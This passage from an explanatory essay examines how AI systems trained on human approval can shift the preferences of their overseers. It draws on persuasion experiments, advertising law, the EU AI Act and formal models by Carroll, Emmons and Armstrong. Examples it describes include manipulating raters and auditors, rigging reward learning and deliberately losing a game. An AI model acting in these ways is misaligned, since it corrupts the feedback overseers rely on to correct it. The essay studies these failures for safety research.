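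| Political advertisements on social media (Allcott and colleagues) | 62,831 users | Candidate ratings, turnout and others | None detected | – |
| Chatbot on candidates (Lin and colleagues) | Over 2,300 people in the US part | Support, 0–100 | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Chatbot and video on immigration (Chen and colleagues) | 19,145 people across both issues and both experiments | Share who support the policy | 20.3 points for the chatbot, 13.5 for the video | – |
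| Chatbot on policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 76,977 people | Agreement, 0–100 | 9.4 points | 36–42% left after a month, for one model |
| Chatbot against human experts (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 6,923 people | Agreement, 0–100 | About 13 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The last figure comes from 2,782 people whom the researchers surveyed again. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. The effects of advertising also fade quickly, according to the earlier work that Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) review.

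A single conversation therefore leaves little behind, but an overseer may talk to the same system every day. If a conversation each month added 10 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated influence survived until the next one, the influence right after a conversation would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, for as long as the conversations continued. This is only an illustration, because none of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up this way. It does suggest that the frequency of contact could matter as much as the strength of any one conversation.

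Nearly all these figures measure opinions about policies, intended votes or sales, not what people value. Much of the change is probably in beliefs. In the comparison with human experts, people changed their minds more when a persuader made more checkable factual claims, and the AI made about 37 per conversation. Someone who changes their view of a housing policy after hearing such claims may still want the same things as before.

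An experiment with real money by Hackenburg and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring people's motives. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Here too the AI argued mainly with facts about what a donation achieves, so even this result may reflect new beliefs rather than a stronger wish to help.

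### Who gains, and who answers back

An advertisement has a sponsor who pays for it and profits if it works, but an AI system can change its overseer's preferences without anyone planning it. In the lasagne example, the manufacturer may sell more robots to satisfied diners, but no one set out to promote lasagne, so a rule requiring sponsors to identify themselves would not apply to anyone. Advertisers can also run only as many advertisements as they can afford, whereas the robot's remarks about pizza cost nothing extra because it was already talking to the diner.

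This comparison favours the AI in one respect. An advertiser always has a reason to promote its product, but the makers of an assistant may have no stake in whether the user prefers pizza or lasagne. They could earn the same good ratings by improving the pizza as by changing the user's preference.

Hayek's reply to Galbraith relied on rival influences, but in the persuasion experiments the AI argued its case for about 15 minutes and nobody argued the other side. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention competing viewpoints as one reason AI might influence people less in ordinary life than in the laboratory.

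Rival voices protect people less as one system supplies more of what they read. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise the news, compare products and draft replies to friends may have chosen between competing assistants only once, years ago. Since then, most rival voices have reached them through the assistant, which selects and rewords what they say. Companies may still compete fiercely for this user, but no one may be competing with the assistant's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a political version of this problem. If both sides in a contest rely on the same few models, the companies that build those models gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access.

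A second AI system could restore some competition, since the user can put the same question to both. But rivals undo each other's influence only where their interests conflict. A soap company will try to talk customers out of a competitor's brand, but it has no reason to make them care less about soap. If every developer trains on users' approval, all the assistants may push people in the same direction, for example towards enjoying agreement. People who compare answers for RLHF have even less protection, because the answers often come from versions of the same model. Hayek's point therefore still holds for an overseer with independent sources of opinion, but it fails to the extent that those opinions reach the overseer through one system, or through several trained the same way.

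### Tailoring, labels and leaving

Many people expect the biggest difference to be that an AI can tailor its persuasion to each person. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that traditional advertising has to appeal broadly, while a model that knows someone's values and weaknesses can choose the arguments that will work on that person. Over time, the model might shift the person's preferences towards its own ends while appearing to serve their wishes, which Gârbacea calls "preference laundering".

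Experiments so far give only modest support to the worry that AI can persuade people more effectively by tailoring its messages to them. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models given details such as a participant's age, party and initial opinion were on average only 0.43 points more persuasive, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Bengio and colleagues cite other studies with gains of around three points.

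The ability to respond may matter more. In the 2025 study, two models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, although Argyle and colleagues saw no clear benefit from interaction either. The models in these studies had a few facts about a stranger. An assistant that has worked with someone for a year has far more information about them, which may make it more persuasive.

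It is also hard to tell when an AI is trying to persuade someone, and this is already a practical problem. Bengio and colleagues write that by early 2026 many companies were starting to place sponsored content in chats or deploy AI sales agents on their websites. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and said that it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chats a "last resort". It also cites estimates that 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

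Salvi and colleagues tested what happens if a company mixes advertising with advice. They randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers choose a book to receive. Anyone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
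| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled their share compared with the search page. A warning and labels did not significantly reduce this effect. Hiding the chatbot's intent made it considerably less influential, but very few people then noticed the steering. The researchers also offered everyone a dollar in exchange for their book. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others, so satisfaction would have been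 a poor way to detect the steering. When they learned about it, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

The rule that people must be able to recognise an advertisement therefore protects them less when the advertisement is a conversation. Knowing a persuader's aims can still help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. But participants in Lin and colleagues' voter study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still shifted their views. Someone who grades a chatbot's answers has less warning than either group, because no one has told them to expect persuasion, and the developers may not know that it is happening.

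People can often escape an influence they dislike. Television viewers can change the channel, and users can close the assistant, though they may lose everything it has learned about their work. But many don't want to leave. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, yet on average they stayed for seven. An overseer can't stop reading what an AI system writes without giving up the supervision. An overseer who leaves can no longer correct the system, whereas an advertiser whose viewers leave has lost some customers.

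### An audience that is also the judge

A man who buys hair dye after seeing an advertisement gives the company money. His purchase doesn't decide whether the company may go on advertising, and no regulator would accept it as proof that the advertisement was fair. Besides training an AI system, an overseer's approval can give the system more authority, as when a manager who has come to trust an AI agent lets it make payments without asking. Some overseers also decide whether a system should run at all. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI with bad objectives could persuade the people whose task is to audit it.

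A defender of the analogy can reasonably reply that advertising platforms already learn from the clicks they cause. A platform records who clicks on what, adjusts its predictions and shows more of whatever worked. If an advertisement makes people want hair dye, their clicks help it reach more people. Political campaigns do something similar by hand. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that experiments help campaigns find which advertisements persuade, and that the gains go mainly to campaigns with enough money to run them at scale. On this view, an AI system that learns from thumbs-up ratings differs from an advertising platform only in degree.

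The objection is right about learning. Hackenburg and colleagues built such a loop for chatbots in a 2025 study. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, then used it to select the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. Open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. An advertising platform that chooses its next advertisement by predicted clicks works on the same principle.

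An advertising platform uses clicks to predict what will sell. Regulators, courts and journalists judge its conduct by other standards, which the advertisements have mostly not changed. An AI system may have no such outside judges. If developers train it on its overseers' ratings and also rely on those ratings to check the training, any influence it has on the overseers affects both the training and the check.

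Even this does not cleanly separate advertising from AI. Companies lobby legislators and advertise to the people who elect them, and a regulator who judged platforms by their click rates would have the same problem. Conversely, a developer could have outsiders check an assistant against standards it has had no chance to affect, which would put the assistant in a position closer to an advertiser's. The remaining difference depends less on the technology than on whether anyone who could correct the system is beyond its influence. Rules modelled on advertising law are at least a reasonable start if such a person exists, though they would need to do more than require labels. Otherwise the analogy fails, because advertising law relies on someone outside the influence to notice breaches and enforce the rules.

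### The European ban on manipulative AI

European lawmakers wrote a separate ban on manipulative AI rather than simply extending the advertising rules. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate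 commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

A chatbot that lied to a safety auditor to get a dangerous system approved could well fall under the ban. The lasagne robot almost certainly would not, because a change of dinner is not a significant harm. Cases between these two are harder. Suppose that over two years an assistant makes its user care less about privacy, and the user then agrees to share medical records. Article 5 is about impaired decisions, but this user may understand what sharing the records involves and no longer mind. It would be hard to show that any technique had impaired the decision, especially if everything the assistant said was true. The word "purposefully" may also make the ban hard to apply, since the developers may never have intended the change, although the article covers effects as well as aims.

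Article 5's ban is stricter than the advertising rules in that no label or disclosure makes a forbidden technique lawful. It is also narrower, because it applies only where significant harm is at least likely, while an advertiser must make even a harmless advertisement recognisable. Slow, truthful influence on what someone values can fall outside both. It isn't an advertisement that anyone must label if no one has paid for it, and a regulator has little basis for acting under Article 5 when no single decision is clearly impaired.

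## Why rewards from a changeable overseer can pay for influence

An AI system can get higher scores by changing its overseer's preferences if the overseer would score it higher after the change. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when influencing the overseer becomes the best way to get high scores.

### A reward function for every state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function with a family of them. It has five parts:

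- S, the states of the outside world, such as the list of videos someone has watched.
- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in.
- A, the AI's possible actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ when the AI takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person would give to this step from cognitive state θ. Each θ has its own function.

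The AI can influence people because the transition function T lets an action affect the person's next cognitive state, θ′, as well as the next state of the world, s′. When the lasagne robot remarks that pizza is unhealthy, the remark leaves the kitchen unchanged but moves the diner slightly towards a cognitive state with a different reward function.

In the model, any of the reward functions can be used to score a step, including one that belongs to a cognitive state the person isn't in at the time. For example, a sober person can have firm views about how an assistant should treat them when they are drunk, even though they know they will disagree then.

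Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function, R_θ, as whatever the best available learning method would infer about how the person, in their present cognitive state, evaluates every possible step. They doubt that anyone could recover a "true" reward function behind these evaluations, if one exists. Under this definition, even being full after a meal can change R_θ, although they agree that this ideally shouldn't count as a change of reward.

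Even if θ is treated as part of the state, so that one reward function covers everything, someone still has to choose whose scores count when the person at the start of a step and the person at the end of it disagree. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such choice turns the model back into an ordinary decision process, provided the state includes the whole history. Because this holds for every choice, the proof doesn't settle which one to make.

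Influence has a precise meaning in this model. Let H be the number of steps, known as the horizon, and let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

that is, if the person's cognitive states develop differently from the inaction baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. If even one of the best policies leaves the person's development alone, there is no incentive in this sense.

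The definition does not depend on the AI's intentions. If developers reward a system purely for behaving unpredictably, and this happens to make its users anxious, the objective creates an influence incentive even though the reward does not depend on the users. The baseline can also be hard to define. A recommender system has to show people something, so "doing nothing" may have to mean showing whatever it would show by default.

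The remaining term is normative ambiguity. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E_π [ Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

where the same θ scores every step. Sometimes a single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, and then it hardly matters which of them does the scoring. If there is no such policy, the situation is normatively ambiguous, and choosing an objective means taking sides between different versions of the same person.

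### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. A recommender system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he stays his original self, or goes back to it if he has already changed. The outside world never changes, so the scores depend only on what the system does and on which Bob is judging:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
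|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he comes to believe it. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see it, even if he later stops believing it. No policy is optimal for both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

A natural objective is to let Bob score each step as the person he is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

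U_current = Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The original Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later exposure at +100. Over two steps, constant exposure earns 0 points and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, exposure earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. Each further step adds 90 points to exposure's lead, so with any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

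Someone might prefer to ask Bob at the end, on the grounds that people often judge better in hindsight. The final self then scores every step:

U_final = Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The system's actions determine which version of Bob evaluates them in retrospect. After a single exposure he is a conspiracy theorist and gives it +100, whereas the original Bob would have given +10 for being left alone. Influence therefore earns more reward even with a horizon of one step, and Bob's initial objection no longer counts. The usual form of RLHF resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues admit that this comparison stretches the idea of preference change, since it treats every word of an answer as a chance to alter what the rater wants from the answer.

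The third option is to let the initial self score everything:

U_initial = Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

A developer might do this by learning a user's reward function once, at the beginning, and then training an assistant to do well by it over long simulated conversations. The original Bob would score each exposure at −100 for as long as it went on, so the best policy is to leave him alone. Over ten steps the totals are:

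| Who scores | Never expose Bob | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| His current self | 100 | 800 |
| His final self | 100 | 1,000 |
| His initial self, the original Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| His initial self, if he was already a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Economists had the same three options with the hair dye. An AI system makes the problem harder because it can search for the policy that scores best on whichever measure its developers chose.

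Real training methods only loosely match these objectives. They match if, among other conditions, the system can recognise a person's cognitive state from what it observes and different people respond to the system in similar ways. Otherwise, the learned reward function mixes the preferences of many people in many cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues think such a mixture is unlikely to balance those preferences correctly. They also examine five other objectives and find that each either still permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use.

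### When the initial self decides

Judging outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if developers learn his reward function before he has been influenced. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when they learned it, the system maximizes reward by keeping him one. If he later stopped believing the theories by chance, the system would maximize reward by converting him back, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will repeat that he wants more of the same.

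Lock-in can start from ordinary circumstances. A man named Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. If the developers train the chatbot on his preferences from that time, it will probably encourage those ways of thinking, even if he would have come to question them without it.

An AI can also influence someone without words. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a robot works with a human player who can carry onions to the pot or take a plate and deliver the soup. Doing a job makes the player like it more. On a scale from 0 to 1, each onion moves the player's taste for carrying onions halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0. A player who starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after one onion and 0.875 after three. Every soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who has come to like carrying onions can get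 up to two points more from each soup. If the player's current preferences determine the reward, the robot can gain by blocking the plates until the player gives in and starts carrying onions. If the player's initial preferences determine it, the robot has a reason to keep this player away from onions, even when carrying one would improve the result, because a single onion would begin to change the player's taste.

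Even an AI that serves someone's original preferences can have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will find that he dislikes the life.

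Derek's initial self wants him to write, so an assistant judged by that self's preferences should get him started and then keep urging him on. Derek then comes to hate being a poet and scores every step of his new life at −10. The argument also works with a larger penalty than 10, so serving someone's original wishes can make their later life arbitrarily bad by their own later judgement. The assistant gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he asked for.

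If the final self does the scoring, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and stop encouraging him just before the scoring, apparently because he then wants to be a poet again and approves of all those years of writing. Scoring by the current self is the only one of the three methods that leaves Derek alone, but it is also one of the two that turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

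### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's case might seem to depend on convenient numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about current-self scoring. Take a finite model with two cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, in which actions have certain results. One particular action, available in a situation the AI can reach, changes the person from θ_old to θ_new, and there is no way back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ:

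r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · U_current(first h steps).

Write s_0 for the state at the start and s* for the state just after the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max_{π′} r̄(π′, s_0, θ_old) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never change the person. Then current-self scoring creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

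In words, if the changed person would give better scores on average than the AI could ever get from the unchanged person, then with enough time it is always best for the AI to change the person. This is because the AI loses points for the change only once. However badly the person scores the AI during the change, that loss is fixed, while the advantage afterwards grows by more than ε per step on average. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

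Changing someone's preferences can increase a system's total reward even if the gain per step is tiny. If the system loses 110 points by making the change and gains 0.01 per step afterwards, it recovers the loss after 11,000 steps. If each recommendation is one step, someone who sees 100 a day reaches that number in less than four months.

The theorem assumes that a point next year counts as much as a point today. If later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, the total advantage has a ceiling and may never make up for the reward lost while gaining influence. With Bob's numbers, influence gives a net gain in the long run only if γ is above 0.55, and an advantage of 0.01 per step would require γ above about 0.9999. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which training may not find. For example, a system can't practise a form of influence that takes a hundred steps if its training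 episodes last only ten.

Short horizons rule out some kinds of influence, but they can also cause influence that a longer horizon would have prevented. Suppose a trusting user scores a clickbait headline at 8 and an ordinary news article at 5 (the numbers are invented, but the pattern comes from Carroll and colleagues). After one piece of clickbait, the user is disillusioned and scores everything at 2. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait immediately, because 8 is more than 5, and collects 26 points in ten steps. A system that plans all ten steps shows nine news articles and saves the clickbait for last, when it can't lower any later scores, and collects 53.

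YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans further ahead may also learn to make people addicted, which takes too many steps for a short-sighted system to learn. Influence can also be the best policy only at intermediate horizons, as in one example from Carroll and colleagues where it is best only for horizons from 6 to 15. In that example, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards.

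It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by how much it was predicted to add to the viewer's watch time in that session. The system didn't plan later recommendations, but its predictions included everything the viewer would watch afterwards. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. Some influence needs no planning, since a language model can win a rater's comparison by flattering the rater in a single answer.

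### What the score no longer measures

Bob still gives scores, and they are as sincere as the diner's ratings of the lasagne, but developers can no longer infer from a higher score that the AI is serving him better. That inference was their reason for choosing the score, and it holds only if the person's standard stays the same.

In Bob's case, the score for a step rises by 90 points, from the +10 that he used to give for being left alone to the +100 that he now gives for conspiracy theories. Part of this comes from the system's new behaviour and part from Bob's new standard, but the split depends on which Bob judges the behaviour:

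| Who judges the behaviour | Change due to behaviour | Change due to the standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −110 | +200 | +90 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | +200 | −110 | +90 |

If Bob's standard had stayed fixed, the 90-point rise would have come entirely from behaviour and would have been good news. Because his standard changed, developers see the same rise whether the system now serves him much better or much worse. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that if alignment is defined only as satisfying the preferences people express, the definition can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by shaping what they come to want.

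Preferences can also drift for reasons unrelated to the AI, as when people change their answers about who should receive a kidney. This drift makes scores harder to interpret, but it doesn't favour any particular behaviour by the AI. When the AI can change the standard it is scored against, training favours behaviour that changes the standard in ways that raise the score, so the harder developers optimise the score, the less they can conclude from it. The score is still useful for predicting what someone will click on or approve of next, which may be all a company wants to know.

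An overseer who is wrong about the facts is in a better position than one whose preferences have been changed. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviews Emmons, who worked out with Lang and other colleagues what RLHF can lead to when people don't see everything an AI does. Emmons compares the AI to a child whose parents have told him to clean the house when he would rather go out and play. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, which Emmons calls deceptive inflation. It occurs when, compared with the policy that is best by the parents' true reward function, the parents overestimate the result by more and also believe the result is better.

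The child can also keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him at work while they watch television. This corrects any impression that he is doing nothing, but the cleaning takes longer and he gets in the way of the television. Emmons calls this overjustification. According to the main theorem, any policy that is best under RLHF but not under the parents' true reward function must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

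Both definitions assume a true reward function that the AI can't change. The parents want a clean house throughout, so if they ever move the couch and find the dirt under it, they will see by their own standards that the child did a bad job. If he had instead persuaded them to stop minding dirt, they could look under every piece of furniture and still think he did a good job.

The two failures therefore need different fixes. For a deceived overseer, developers can at least define the right target as the score the person would give if their beliefs were correct. More information, better tools or a second inspector may bring the actual score closer to it. Developers have no equivalent target for an overseer whose values have changed, because to define one they would first have to decide which values are correct.

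Deception can be hard to correct even when the standard is fixed. The parents have to think of moving the couch, and they may not be able to if the AI's work is too complicated for them to inspect. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies systems whose observed rewards can differ from the true ones. Even under strong simplifying assumptions, a system that knows about the problem and tries to compensate may end up nearly as far from the best possible result as it could be. But this finding assumes that a true reward exists, because without one there would be no best possible result to compare against.

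In the vehicle game of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, as in the deception cases, the payoffs behind people's stated preferences stayed the same, so designers who know which standard people were using can still infer those payoffs.

### Whether the old preferences deserve more weight than the new

A defender of current-self scoring can ask what is wrong with Bob's new preferences. Bob holds them sincerely, and he gets a lot out of his conspiracy theories. The original Bob's score of −100 counted in full, but later scores outweighed it. If the scores are right, the defender says, Bob is better off, and objecting on behalf of a person who no longer exists is just a prejudice in favour of the earlier Bob.

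The objection assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the conspiracy theorist, and that we can add points from different times in a life. Carroll and colleagues note that both assumptions are contested. Both are also more doubtful here than in most cases, because the learning method gets scores from each Bob separately and has no way to put them on a common scale.

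If each version of Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, the totals don't measure how much either of them cares. The defender might say that the original Bob could have reported a lower number if he minded so much, since over ten steps any score below −800 for the first exposure would have prevented it. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores until exposure gave the higher total again, and the original Bob could lower his further, and so on without end.

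The best reply to the objection is a different example, in which the two selves agree:

| | AI does nothing | AI influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer the AI to do nothing, by 5 points. As with Bob, doing nothing keeps the person in their original state or returns them to it. Yet under current-self scoring, the AI earns the most by influencing the person at every step except the last, because the influenced self gives every action 20 points more than the original self does. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. This policy goes against both the old preferences and the new ones, so the objection's defence of the new preferences does not apply to it.

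Someone who starts scoring everything higher may be happier, or may only have become a more generous marker, like a teacher who starts giving everyone an A. The scores could be the same in either case, so an AI that learns from them will treat the two cases alike.

The objection is partly right, because preferences don't gain special authority by coming first. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's: +10 and −100 while she is tired, −100 and +100 once she is energised. Many people who would side with the original Bob would side with the energised Diana, though others would find the nudging paternalistic.

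Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no general rule based only on the scores and how they change can make the AI leave Bob alone but get Diana off the couch. Treating them differently requires information that the model leaves out, such as how each change came about, or whether Bob and Diana would accept it if they understood what the AI was doing.

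## Inferring what a person wants when the AI can change the answer

The recommender system could gain by changing Bob because Bob supplied its scores. An alternative is reward inference, where the AI acts on its own conclusion about what a person wants, so it has no scores to inflate. But an assistant usually has to act while still learning, and its actions can affect the evidence it learns from.

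The blog post *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of an internet forum. The bot earns a reward for admitting people who have the right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. If it can send users any message, it can tell a stranger the password and then ask for it. When the stranger enters it correctly, the bot counts one more person with the right to enter. The bot gains by changing what it will conclude about a person, whereas the AI in the dynamic-reward model gained by changing what a person wanted.

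### Finding out an answer and choosing one

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it. They define a learning process as any rule that turns the AI's whole history of actions and observations into probabilities for the possible reward functions. The process is uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts that the AI can't change and that determine the reward function. It is riggable if the AI's actions can push the expected result of the learning in some direction, and unriggable otherwise.

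The word "expected" matters because all learning changes what the learner believes. Armstrong's *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of an AI that should serve one reward function if a tossed coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. Nobody has seen the result yet. Looking at the coin will make the AI certain which function to serve, but beforehand each is equally likely, so deciding to look favours neither. Turning the coin to heads by hand would favour the first reward function.

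In symbols, let h be a complete history, π the AI's policy and μ the environment, meaning everything about the world that determines what the AI will observe. The AI doesn't know μ and starts with a prior ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability. The learning process ρ is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, linking environments to reward functions, such that for every reward function R and every history h

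P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The AI's actions then matter only through what they reveal about μ. For riggability, write e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R for the average reward function after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point h_m that the AI has reached,

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π.

The AI tries to maximise the expected value of R(h), where R is the reward function it has learned by the end. It therefore has an incentive to learn a reward function that is easy to satisfy, if the learning process allows this.

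### A child asks for career advice

In the main example of Armstrong and colleagues, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child who ends up with the banker's reward function gets 10, and one who ends up with the doctor's gets 1. Whether the child is learning anything depends on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

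| The child's belief | Expected reward from asking the mother | From asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But a child who already knows that they disagree, and what each will say, learns nothing by asking. Choosing which parent to ask then amounts to choosing the career, so a child who maximises reward will ask the mother.

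If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't push the result towards banking, because each parent is equally likely to recommend it. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is right, while asking the father would make the child certain that medicine is. No single fact about the world could make both conclusions right, so the process is influenceable.

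Rigging can also lead an AI to do worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the parents disagree, and asking the mother now loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because her answer leads to the banker's reward function and 9 points, while the father's leads to the doctor's and 1 point. Yet both reward functions give more points for asking the father, 10 rather than 9 under the banker's and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI following an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, but that any riggable process can lead to one if someone suitably relabels the reward functions.

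### A chess player who tries to lose

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example from the paper, an AI is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the AI can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. The AI has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the reward function that favours white whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will press the switch, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

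The paper's main theorem is that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart may have a larger set of imaginable environments, but it produces the same observations with the same probabilities and the same average reward function after every history. The AI's best policy is therefore the same under both.

The theorem offers limited reassurance. It guarantees that some set of facts would make the AI's behaviour count as learning, but the environments can be very strange, and the facts need not be ones anyone wanted the AI to learn. Armstrong's *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) illustrates the case of independent parents with a ghost that has already decided on the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. The child would hear the same answers with the same probabilities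 as before, but would now be learning a fact, the ghost's opinion. One can do the same for the chess game by imagining that fate has chosen which colour should win and makes the coin land accordingly, whether or not the AI presses the switch. The AI that loses on purpose is then following fate's choice.

An unriggable process without such a fact behind it can also become riggable when the child learns more. If the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance she will say banker, asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. The child then has a reason to ask the mother because of the answer she is likely to give. The ghost's diary would not create this incentive, because it would change what the child expects from both parents equally.

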